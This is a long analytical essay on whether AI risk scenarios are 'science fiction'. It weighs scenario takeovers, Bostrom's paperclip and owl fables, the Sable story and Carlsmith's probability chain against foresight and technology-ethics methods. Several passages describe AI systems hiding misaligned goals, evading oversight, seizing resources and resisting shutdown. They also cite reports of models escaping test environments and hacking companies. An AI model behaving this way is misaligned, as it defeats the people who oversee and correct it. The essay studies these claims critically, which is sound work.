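# Judging AI risk scenarios by the standards of technology ethics and foresight

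## What does it mean to call an AI risk scenario science fiction?

AI risk scenarios describe how artificial intelligence could cause very large harm, including human extinction. Researchers, company executives and campaigners use them to argue for safety research, regulation and sometimes a halt to AI development. Most of the systems in these scenarios do not exist yet, so critics often call the scenarios science fiction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in 2019 that, without more insight into the nature of intelligence, such speculation would "remain in the realm of science fiction" and could not serve as a basis for policy.

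Both sides of the argument now appear in ordinary news coverage. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. It also mentions sceptics who think that talk of doomsday distracts from the technology's more immediate effects. Their point may be about evidence, priorities or motives, and the phrase "science fiction" could refer to any of these.

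### Scenario, forecast and foresight

A scenario is a description of one possible course of future events, without a claim that it will happen. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or a probability that it will, which anyone can later score against the outcome. Foresight is organised work on several possible futures, with or without probabilities, to inform decisions.

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, retell how Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, adopted it after Hollywood had dropped it in favour of "screenplay". Kahn reportedly liked that it emphasised making up a story rather than forecasting. Spaniol and Rowland then searched the literature on scenario planning for sentences beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are". They found 405, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the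 words in them to produce a composite definition. It defines a scenario as a possible and plausible narrative about the future that deals with outside forces the planner does not control and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives.

A word count can only show how a field talks, and most of this sample came from one school of planners. But the definition is enough to answer the crudest form of the science-fiction charge. Scenarios are "necessarily fiction", as Spaniol and Rowland put it, so it is no objection to an AI scenario that somebody invented it. The definition is also a problem for people who defend AI risk scenarios, because a single story presented without alternatives falls short of what planners mean by "scenario".

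### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if there are positive reasons to think it could occur. Its probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely it is, and people call it probable when that number is high.

A risk can be plausible but improbable. It is possible that a milk tanker will overturn outside a house and fill the cellar with milk, but there is no evidence that it will. It is plausible that the river will flood the cellar if the house stands below the embankment, the water came within a few inches of the top two springs ago, and nobody has cleared the drain since. An insurer with fifty years of local records might still put the chance of that flood at 2% a year. A homeowner who insures against it has not made a mistake.

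People in the AI debate often blur these three together. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, told TVW that the median AI researcher in one survey saw about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside an AI lab can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The insurer's 2% is based on fifty years of floods, while the 10% is not based on any comparable record. That makes it a much stranger kind of estimate, though not necessarily a worthless one.

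### The takeover story and its rivals

An AI takeover scenario is one in which AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs against the wishes of the people affected. In a typical version, a company trains a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work, including designing better AI. Training gives the system goals its makers did not intend, but it behaves well while they can still correct it. Meanwhile, it collects money, computing power and access to other systems. By the time its makers notice, they can no longer switch it off, and from then on it decides whether people live or die.

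Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists five abilities that present systems would have to improve greatly before they could kill everyone: planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

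This story is one of several in circulation. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifesto-like texts from groups with very different views. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role science plays, and how much room there is for human choice.

MIRI's text predicts that a misaligned superintelligence (one far more capable than people, with goals at odds with theirs) will disempower and wipe out humanity, and it calls for a global "off switch" for AI development. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes growing abundance driven by markets and technology. He treats regulators and pessimists as the enemy and dismisses critics by referring to Frankenstein and the Terminator. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms to marginalised communities, starts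 from present inequality. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, DAIR expects AI to go on entrenching that inequality unless affected communities gain power over research.

Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that each treats the future as fixed unless the reader adopts its remedy. They acknowledge that one text per group gives only a snapshot. "Deterministic" is also a strong word for documents that all end by asking people to do something. MIRI's claim is better described as a conditional forecast of extinction unless governments stop the work. But if governments did stop the work, nobody would ever find out whether the forecast had been right.

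Oldenburg and Papyshev are nonetheless right that each group tells one story where a foresight exercise would produce several. A speaker who presents a takeover as the default outcome is making a forecast rather than offering a scenario, and should give the kind of support that forecasts need.

### Five claims in one phrase

The fullest recent statement of the science-fiction charge comes from the Belgrade artist and researcher Dejan Grba, in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a conference essay that circulated again as a preprint in February 2026. Grba borrows a useful definition of the genre. Science fiction starts from an invented novelty that has a scientific explanation inside the story, and the novelty need not be able to exist outside it. He thinks that AI speculation has the same structure, and he makes five separate complaints about it:

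1. Nobody can test the scenarios.
2. Their technical premises lack support.
3. The narrative does the persuading.
4. The scenarios draw attention away from present harms.
5. They serve the interests of the people who tell them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a company could profit from a sound warning, and a scholar with no personal stake could spend a career on a warning that nobody can test.

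*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the sharpest version of the complaint about testing. The three, who run an AI company, criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to human ones and, once they are strong enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof from an existing hostile superintelligence.

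That demand is fair, but the same essay argues that experience counts against the book, because millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting. The two complaints conflict, since a theory is testable to the extent that daily experience can count against it. Barnett and colleagues can consistently say that Yudkowsky and Soares have reinterpreted their theory whenever new evidence came in. To settle whether they have, one would look for indicators, meaning observable events that somebody named in advance as making the scenario more or less credible, and check who named them and when.

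Grba raises a different obstacle, which is that the arrival of human-level AI would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases against which to check their probabilities. This is a bigger problem for probability estimates than for judgments of plausibility, which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of 81 papers, treat as the only available standard for futures that nobody can prove or disprove. Oldenburg and Papyshev propose that policymakers treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate. They also acknowledge the objection that some catastrophes become observable only when it is too late. Nuclear regulators could revise their rules after Three Mile Island, but the takeover scenario allows no second attempt. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open whether smaller AI failures will provide a similar warning.

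In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes of superintelligent systems, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He calls recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will design its own more capable successors, a "rhetorical crutch" for discussing science-fiction scenarios without the technical details. Grba makes the same complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes how such a system might take over the world but, on Grba's reading, never explains how it would come to exist.

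This claim can be assessed by checking each premise against the behaviour of real systems and by considering engineering arguments about what comes next. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attempts the first. It divides the catastrophe thesis into an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, compares each with the record from 2023 to 2025, and finds none of the required phenomena. The procedure is sound, but its results go out of date quickly. By September 2026 Axios was reporting recent cases of AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously. Those cases fall far short of a takeover and don't establish superintelligence, but they make it harder to dismiss disobedient software as fiction. The lack of such phenomena in the record is also limited as proof, because the scenario is about systems more capable than the ones in the record.

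Some who object to narrative work on scenarios themselves. In *Why Public Intellectuals Promote an Overly Simplistic Future*, the foresight scholar Fergnani finds that prominent AI warnings "rely on an appeal to emotions as their driving force". One of his examples is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compares today's AI to an amoeba and asks his audience to imagine the AI equivalent of a T-rex. Fergnani wants to see the chain of events that would lead from one to the other. Grba repeats a quick test for such passages, which is to replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and see whether the meaning changes.

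A more careful version of that test is to remove the whole story and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does not, the argument depended on the story rather than just using it as an illustration. Whether stories move people has to be tested by experiment. In a study that Fergnani helped to run at the National University of Singapore, people who read about a negative future felt worse than those who read about a positive or mixed one, but they did not necessarily change their own plans. The result does not show whether such stories change what people believe about AI.

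The two remaining complaints don't address whether a takeover could happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, warn that a focus on extinction "may prevent us from addressing AI’s disruptive dangers to society today". One could check this claim about attention by tracking news coverage, research funding and legislation, but it is hard to know what these would have looked like without the focus on extinction.

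Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, offers a sequence of events as evidence. A US government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 left societal collapse out of their lists of AI risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an industry-backed warning of extinction, and a few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This order of events fits his account, but it would also fit others, such as a reaction to ChatGPT, which had appeared the year before. If he is right about the cause, he has shown that the warnings did harm, which does not make them false.

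Kayser-Bril also accuses the AI industry of self-interest, arguing that it "floods the zone with potential future risks" where the tobacco industry sowed doubt. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise treats extinction as the industry's own story, and O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes "prophets" who present themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from what they build. Grba explains how this could benefit leading companies. They say that advanced AI is dangerous and that not every developer will be careful, which implies that only they should hold a licence. A Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, adds that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation.

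Lobbying records and company conduct are the evidence to check when asking whether a warning about AI is self-interested. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. But a warning can also cause trouble for a company. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI, a congresswoman responded by demanding a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Scepticism can be self-interested too, since Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Barnett and colleagues open their essay by remarking that critics expect their work to destroy the world.

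A speaker's motives are a good reason to discount claims that others have to take on trust, but they matter much less when anyone can check the premises. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that the industry's leaders may be self-serving but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Grba's essay would be stronger if it separated judgments of people from judgments of their claims. It cites an offensive email that Bostrom sent in 1996 and the frauds of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, neither of which has any bearing on whether engineers can control an advanced AI system. On that question, Grba concedes it is plausible that engineers may irreversibly entrust critical tasks to powerful systems without adequate means of control.

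### Four methods for unbuilt technology

Before AI, people had to judge other technologies that did not yet exist. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this responsibly, including Alfred Nordmann, who criticizes what he calls "speculative ethics". Other scholars have developed procedures for doing it.

The philosopher Philip Brey developed anticipatory technology ethics, which looks for ethical issues in a technology itself, in the artifacts engineers build with it, and in the applications people find for those artifacts. In ethical technology assessment, from Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson, reviewers go through a checklist of ethical questions repeatedly as a technology develops. Reviewers using plausibility tests examine the reasons to think a scenario could occur, without having to assign it a probability. In a Delphi panel, experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds and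 see a summary of one another's answers between rounds, so they can revise their views without having to defer to the most senior expert.

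## Is the story the argument, or only an illustration of it?

Before applying any of these methods to a scenario, a reader needs to know what its author is using it for. The same story can serve different purposes in an argument, and the test it has to pass depends on the purpose.

### Four jobs for a story

Suppose a fire inspector tells a hotel owner a story in which a guest props open a fire door, a curtain catches fire, and smoke fills the stairs before anybody wakes up.

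She may be illustrating a general claim. If she has already explained how smoke rises through an open stairwell, the story only makes the explanation easier to picture. Her case wouldn't be weakened if the owner objected that his hotel has blinds instead of curtains, because it depends on how smoke behaves.

The curtains matter more if she is showing that something is possible. Perhaps the owner has said that fire can't spread in a stone building, and she replies by describing one way it could. One route is enough to refute the claim, but every step of it has to work. Cooper (2005) describes this reasoning in *Thought Experiments*. The person imagining the scenario adjusts her picture of the world to fit a series of "what if" questions. If she ends up with a consistent picture, the scenario is possible, and if she can't build one, it isn't. The result depends on the accuracy of the picture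 she started with, so someone with false beliefs about stone could consistently imagine a fire that could not happen.

A story can also supply a premise by analogy. The inspector might describe a fire at a hotel across town and argue that the owner's hotel would burn the same way. The owner should then compare the features of the two buildings that affect how fire spreads. If the other hotel had wooden stairs and his are concrete, her story supports her conclusion much less, even if it is accurate.

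Or she may be predicting that a guest will prop open that door this summer. That is a forecast, so she should say how often guests do such things, and in September everyone can check whether she was right. Readers can check the AI 2027 scenario in a similar way because it puts dates on its events.

Authors seldom say whether a story is their argument or only an illustration of it, and its role can change during a debate. Someone who presented a story as a prediction may call it an illustration once critics find mistakes in it.

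### The removal test

One way to tell whether a story is the argument or only an illustration is to remove it. A reader can write down the conclusion exactly as strongly as the author states it, then write out the remaining premises as plain sentences, without the story's characters and props, and check whether the conclusion still follows.

If the conclusion still follows without the story, the story was only an illustration, and mistakes in its plot don't count against the argument. Otherwise, the argument depends on the story, and the reader has to work out what the story contributed, write that down as a premise, and ask what supports it. An argument that passes this test can still be unsound, since all its remaining premises could be false, but readers can at least see what they are.

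The test assumes that a reader can put into plain sentences whatever a story adds to an argument. The philosopher of science John Norton defends this assumption in *On Thought Experiments* (2004), where he calls thought experiments in science "merely picturesque argumentation". He thinks that anything they teach about the world must come from what people already know, by ordinary deduction or induction, and he has yet to find one in science that he can't rewrite as an explicit argument. He also points out that thought experiments sometimes mislead, so people can rely on them only if they can tell a good one from a bad one by reading it. He thinks people recognise a good one by its logical form.

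One of Norton's examples is a rod cut from a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves. According to special relativity, a moving object shortens in its direction of travel. If the rod glides towards the plate at an angle, it becomes shorter than the slot and passes through. But for an observer riding on the rod, the plate is moving, so the slot shrinks and the rod should no longer fit. This contradiction comes from picturing the rod and the slot as parallel from both points of view, not from the claim that moving objects shrink. According to relativity, they are tilted relative to each other for the observer on the rod, and the rod still goes through. The false assumption is hard to see in the picture, but it is easy to spot once Norton writes the argument as numbered steps.

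Few philosophers have fully accepted Norton's view. The best-known reply is Tamar Szabó Gendler's, which examines Galileo's argument against the Aristotelian theory that heavier bodies fall faster. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, then by that theory the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, Gendler (1998) argues that reasoning about particular objects in an imaginary scene can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. James Brown goes further, holding that a few special thought experiments give people direct access to the laws of nature.

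Norton agrees with Gendler that thought experiments can expose faults in a set of concepts and suggest how to fix them, but he says plain arguments can do this too, as when Russell's paradox overthrew the naive conception of sets. He also asks how, if imagined scenes have some further power, anyone can tell when it is working. The scene with the rod and the slot, for example, makes it almost irresistible to blame the wrong thing.

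Judging AI scenarios may not require settling this question. One candidate for the extra ingredient, which Norton discusses, is knowledge that people have absorbed from experience without putting it into words. Galileo's readers had seen objects fall all their lives, but nobody has ever dealt with a superintelligence. Readers of AI stories do have relevant experience of the people in them, such as the manager who ignores a warning because a rival is about to launch, and a list of premises might lose some of what that experience adds. But readers have little except other stories to help them judge what the machine would do, so it is reasonable to ask for the premises there.

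### The paperclip maximizer

The most famous story in the field takes up only a few sentences of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper that Bostrom calls a "cartoonish sketch". He imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Well-meaning programmers might build it by mistake, and it would then turn first the earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* reprinted the paper in 2009, which probably strengthened the charge that the story is science fiction.

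With the paperclips deleted, two premises are left, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends both of them:

1. More or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Agents of many kinds will therefore have reason to keep themselves running, protect their goals from alteration, improve their abilities and technology, and acquire resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.

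Bostrom concludes from these premises that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal would leave human interests alone. This conclusion doesn't depend on the paperclip example. Bostrom himself replaces it with an AI that calculates the digits of pi and another that counts the grains of sand on Boracay.

A common objection is that nobody would tell a superintelligence to make paperclips. That is probably true, but it does not count against either thesis. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a summary of the thought experiment, gives the unlikelihood of that instruction as one reason for choosing the example. The other reason is that paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

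A stronger criticism concerns how much the theses establish. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are logically possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition concerns a superintelligence without serious rivals. He allows that an agent competing with others of similar power might not find it worthwhile, and that the strategic considerations are not yet fully understood. The two theses therefore imply that we can't assume a superintelligence would be safe, but not that it would kill us.

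The story depends more on the AI being a maximizer than on its making paperclips. Bostrom argues in a footnote that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources forever so that it could keep recounting them to be surer of the number. But he is describing an agent that always takes the action with the best expected result by its own standards, however tiny the improvement, and for which recounting has no relevant downside. An AI that stopped when the job was good enough would behave differently. Anyone who uses the story to warn about real AI systems therefore has to argue separately that those systems will resemble such maximizers.

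### The sparrows and the owl

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* opens with an unfinished fable. Some sparrows, tired after days of nest-building, decide that an owl would make life easier. It could build their nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. Their leader replies that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. The flock flies off to search, and the few who stay behind find that taming is hard to study without an owl to practise on.

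The moral is that people should learn to control superintelligent AI before they build it. If the fable is the whole argument, deleting it leaves nothing from which the moral could follow. To get the conclusion back, one would have to write something like this:

1. A superintelligence could overpower the people who made it.
2. It would be inclined to harm them unless they had given it suitable goals.
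3. Once it existed, they would not have time to learn how to control it.
4. They could learn something useful about controlling it beforehand.

The fable makes all of these feel obvious because everyone knows what owls do to small birds. But the sparrows did not shape the owl's appetites, whereas developers shape an AI system throughout its training. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, has the same worry about a related analogy, which compares people facing superintelligent AI to chimpanzees facing people. He notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

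The analogy also breaks down because engineers can practice by studying weaker AI systems before they build stronger ones, while sparrows can't raise a series of slightly larger birds to see when the trouble starts. Whether lessons from the weaker systems carry over is a serious question that the fable doesn't help answer.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on the fable, because the rest of his book argues separately for its premises. Someone who retells the fable without those arguments offers only an analogy. The same story can therefore illustrate an argument in one setting and be the whole argument in another.

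### Sable and the parables

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains far more story than either of these. Its first part makes the argument, with parables and analogies along the way. The second part is one long scenario about an AI called Sable, which includes a global pandemic and ends in human extinction. With the stories gone, the argument outlined earlier comes down to roughly four premises:

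1. Engineers who use anything like current methods can't choose what an AI will end up wanting.
2. A superintelligence trained in this way would have preferences alien to human ones.
3. Acting on those preferences would kill people as a side effect.
4. Nobody would be able to stop it.

If all four are true, anyone who builds such a machine with such methods will kill everyone. On this reconstruction, the argument doesn't need Sable, as the authors intend. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several. It explains that stories can be compelling where dry reasoning is not, but warns readers against fixing on one narrative, since a long series of plausible choices quickly adds up to an improbable whole. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the same site, adds that the arguments in the first part "are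 what ultimately carry the case".

A video adaptation of the book gives some support to this, because its makers changed the story without affecting the four premises. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its retelling* lists the changes. The makers simplified or cut several plot points to fit the story and the core arguments into 40 minutes. They also made Sable more like existing AI systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares had given it abilities that the best models lacked, such as reasoning in raw numerical vectors instead of ordinary language.

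Critics were less willing to set the stories aside. Barnett and colleagues complain that a reader would expect evidence from a book with such a title but instead gets "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies". They note that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a fictional story. That is a fair description, but objecting to the amount of fiction is a literary complaint. Their charge of vague theory would weaken the book's argument if it were correct, because it concerns the premises. Kraus (2025) also criticizes the case itself in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare.

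Some of the analogies in the first part are harder to remove from the argument than the Sable story. To support the claim that engineers can't choose what an AI will want, the book compares training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants yet produced people who use contraception. The argument relies on this comparison for a premise, so the similarities need checking. Both processes reward behaviour without directly specifying a goal, but natural selection had no engineers to inspect the results partway through and change the process. A reader who finds the comparison weak can reasonably ask for other evidence that training goes wrong in this way, and the premise is then only as strong as that evidence.

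The story of Sable is also harder to remove from the argument than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest if one takes the book's title literally, because the title has no "probably" in it. They say that Sable follows one route among many "that all lead to the same endpoint", and they invite anyone who doubts this to write an equally detailed story of how everything goes. In their experience, the optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align (to give the goals its makers intend) or unrealistically powerless. This uses stories as evidence. The claim that every route ends badly rests partly on a collection of imagined routes, and Sable is the only one the book tells at length. Without that collection, a reader could accept the book's first part as a good reason to expect disaster and still think that a few routes end differently.

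The authors could answer that the first part already rules out every happy ending. In that case the failed optimistic stories add nothing, and the dispute is only about whether the four premises hold without exception. If the stories do add something, critics are right to examine them, and calling Sable an illustration doesn't exempt it.

### An argument without a story

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He defends a conclusion close to Yudkowsky and Soares's, though he is much less confident of it, and he tells no story. He sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

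| By 2070: | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
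| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

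Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a story. The chimpanzees appear only in his introduction, and the six premises stand without them. Critics can also say exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith himself has doubts about the step from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts his premises into its own list of claims and examines the evidence for some of them, which would be hard to do with a fable.

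The numbers are less solid than they look, as Carlsmith says repeatedly. His low and high estimates for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. People tend to avoid giving any premise a very high probability, so arguments with more premises usually produce lower totals. The total is also a lower bound, because this kind of catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gave about 5%, but this is weak confirmation because he already knew the longer version's result.

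Leaving out the story doesn't supply evidence either. Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise comes from a personal forecast that he doesn't defend in the report. The report is still a scenario, because its premises describe a sequence of events, though without characters. He admits that this sequence feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. The report is also a prediction, because he attaches a date and a probability, although he doubts that the premises are worded precisely enough for a prediction market.

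### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky himself gave one of the clearest warnings against arguing from stories. In October 2007, eighteen years before Sable, he published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that more than half the time when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, people immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

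His main objection is that a story has to follow one possible future, while an honest forecaster spreads probability over many. In his parody, a hero boarding an alien spaceship has a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% probability of carrying a crowbar and a 45% probability of carrying a mysterious black discus. Nobody would read a novel written this way. He thinks even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first, so they choose one weapon and move on.

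Yudkowsky also thinks that stories make people skip most of the reasoning needed to single out a scenario. In information theory, one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. He treats the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a hundred-bit proposition, so it would take about 98 bits of evidence just to get it onto a shortlist of four. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has picked that scenario from an enormous number of possibilities without any evidence. The figures are only illustrative, but he makes a good point that choosing which scenario to discuss is already a large part of the reasoning.

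People don't have to believe a film for it to affect them in this way. Yudkowsky observes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date of the nuclear war in *The Terminator*, but that people treat the film more like a historical case from some other planet. He once caught himself doing this when he argued that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel was unrepresentative because the man had lost most of his hardware, as though the man had been real.

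Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit quite the same fallacy with the Sable story, since they wrote it to accompany an argument and tell readers not to take it as evidence. But the effect on memory that Yudkowsky described in 2007 doesn't depend on a writer's intentions, and many readers will remember the story's pandemic long after they have forgotten the argument's premises.

Critics of AI risk can also mistake a story for the argument. When Andreessen brings up the Terminator to dismiss his opponents, he is attacking a story that can be removed without weakening their case. Bostrom's argument, for example, does not include the Terminator, and neither of its two premises depends on such a story.

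## How can ethics assess a technology that has not been built?

Ethicists who want to judge a technology early need facts about it that nobody has yet. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) writes that they can err either by speculating about devices that nobody will ever build or by deciding that they have nothing to say until a technology exists. In a companion paper, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (2012), he adds that by then the technology is much harder to steer in a better direction.

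A cautious approach, which Brey calls the generic approach, is to discuss only what will be true of a technology in almost any form. While engineers were still developing nuclear power, they knew that every kind of reactor would produce radioactive waste, so people could discuss the waste without predicting the reactors. In the forecasting approach, ethicists instead predict particular devices and uses and examine the issues these would raise. They might predict that doctors will use nanoparticles to carry drugs to one part of the body, and then ask what patients would need to know before they could consent. This approach identifies more issues, but some will concern devices that are never built. Brey prefers it to the extent that forecasts can be reliable.

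Arguments about AI divide in a similar way. Bostrom's two theses are generic, because they concern what nearly any highly intelligent agent would have reason to do. The Sable story follows one system through one series of events, so it is as detailed as a forecast.

### Ethical technology assessment

The United States Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies, and several European parliaments later did the same. Assessors mostly looked at safety, health and the environment. *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)* (Palm and Hansson, 2006) argues that assessments should also cover ethics, since new technologies often raise ethical problems that nobody has faced before.

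In eTA, an ethicist works alongside the developers throughout a project. *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment* (Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey, 2015) describes such ethicists as "sparring partners" for developers and decision-makers. The ethicist learns from the engineers what the technology does, and from existing technology assessments how it may affect society, then compares these features and effects with a list of ethical issues. If she finds a conflict, she reports it to the designers or policymakers while they can still act on it, and she repeats the process as the project continues.

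She doesn't try to see far ahead. Palm and Hansson disclaim any "crystal ball ambitions" and offer eTA as a cheap alternative to a full assessment, confined to the implications of what people already know about the technology. (Whether ethicists should look further ahead than that is a dispute of its own.) Their checklist has nine items:

1. How information spreads and what people do with it
2. Control, influence and power
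3. Changes in how people meet and keep in touch
4. Privacy
5. Sustainability
6. Human reproduction
7. Justice, including for women and minorities
8. Relations between countries
9. Effects on people's values

In telecare, for example, nurses monitor patients at home through a phone or computer link instead of seeing them in a clinic. The third item would lead the ethicist to ask about patients who see nobody but their nurse all week, and the fourth would lead them to ask who can read the patients' measurements.

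Brey thinks Palm and Hansson's method is workable but vague. It doesn't specify what the ethicist should find out from developers, or how to turn that knowledge into an ethical judgement. He also thinks their list is too short, since it leaves out autonomy, human dignity and informed consent.

*Beyond checklists*, by Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, also uses telecare as its main example, but makes the more fundamental criticism that eTA looks only for harm. A telecare nurse who can't see her patients can't make hasty judgements from their appearance, so she is less likely to discriminate against some of them. The example is a little optimistic, because a voice on the phone also reveals age, sex and accent, but an assessor looking only for adverse effects would miss any such benefit.

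They also object that the checklist fixes the issues in advance, although a technology can change the standards by which people judge it. The contraceptive pill separated sex from having children, which contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. An assessor with such a checklist in the 1950s would have judged the pill by norms that it was about to change. A single list for all technologies also ignores differences between users. Some heart patients stopped using a portable monitor at work and on public transport because they feared its beeps would reveal their condition.

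Kiran and colleagues conclude that assessors who use checklists often approve or reject a technology from outside its development. They would prefer ethicists to take part in that development and ask how the technology could come to play a desirable role.

The complaint that the method focuses on harm is accurate, because Palm and Hansson's stated purpose was to find early signs of negative implications. The complaint that it keeps ethicists outside development is less convincing, because they meet the developers at every stage. Nielsen and colleagues also report that Palm and Hansson wanted the moral framework to develop alongside the technology, so they didn't mean the nine items as a fixed code. Still, a busy reviewer may well treat the list as complete and consider nothing beyond it.

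In *Ethics and technology assessment*, Hansson (2024) still recommends the checklist, along with ethical risk analysis and the ethical matrix. Bhalla, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancement of Ethical Frameworks and Outline of Detailed Ethics Framework*, describe a matrix from food and farming that has a row for each affected party, including the farm animals, and columns for wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. The user fills in every cell, which makes it harder to overlook interests such as a hen's freedom to move.

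In the same chapter, Hansson thinks that a focus on "unrealistic scenarios with little practical relevance" has often held back the ethics of emerging technologies, a complaint directly relevant to the science-fiction charge. In his view, ethicists should learn from technology assessors to study reasonably plausible developments. In the earlier example, that means studying the river flood and not the milk tanker. The advice is sensible, but applying it to AI requires a way to tell which scenarios are plausible, and a list of values doesn't provide one.

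### Two steps towards ATE

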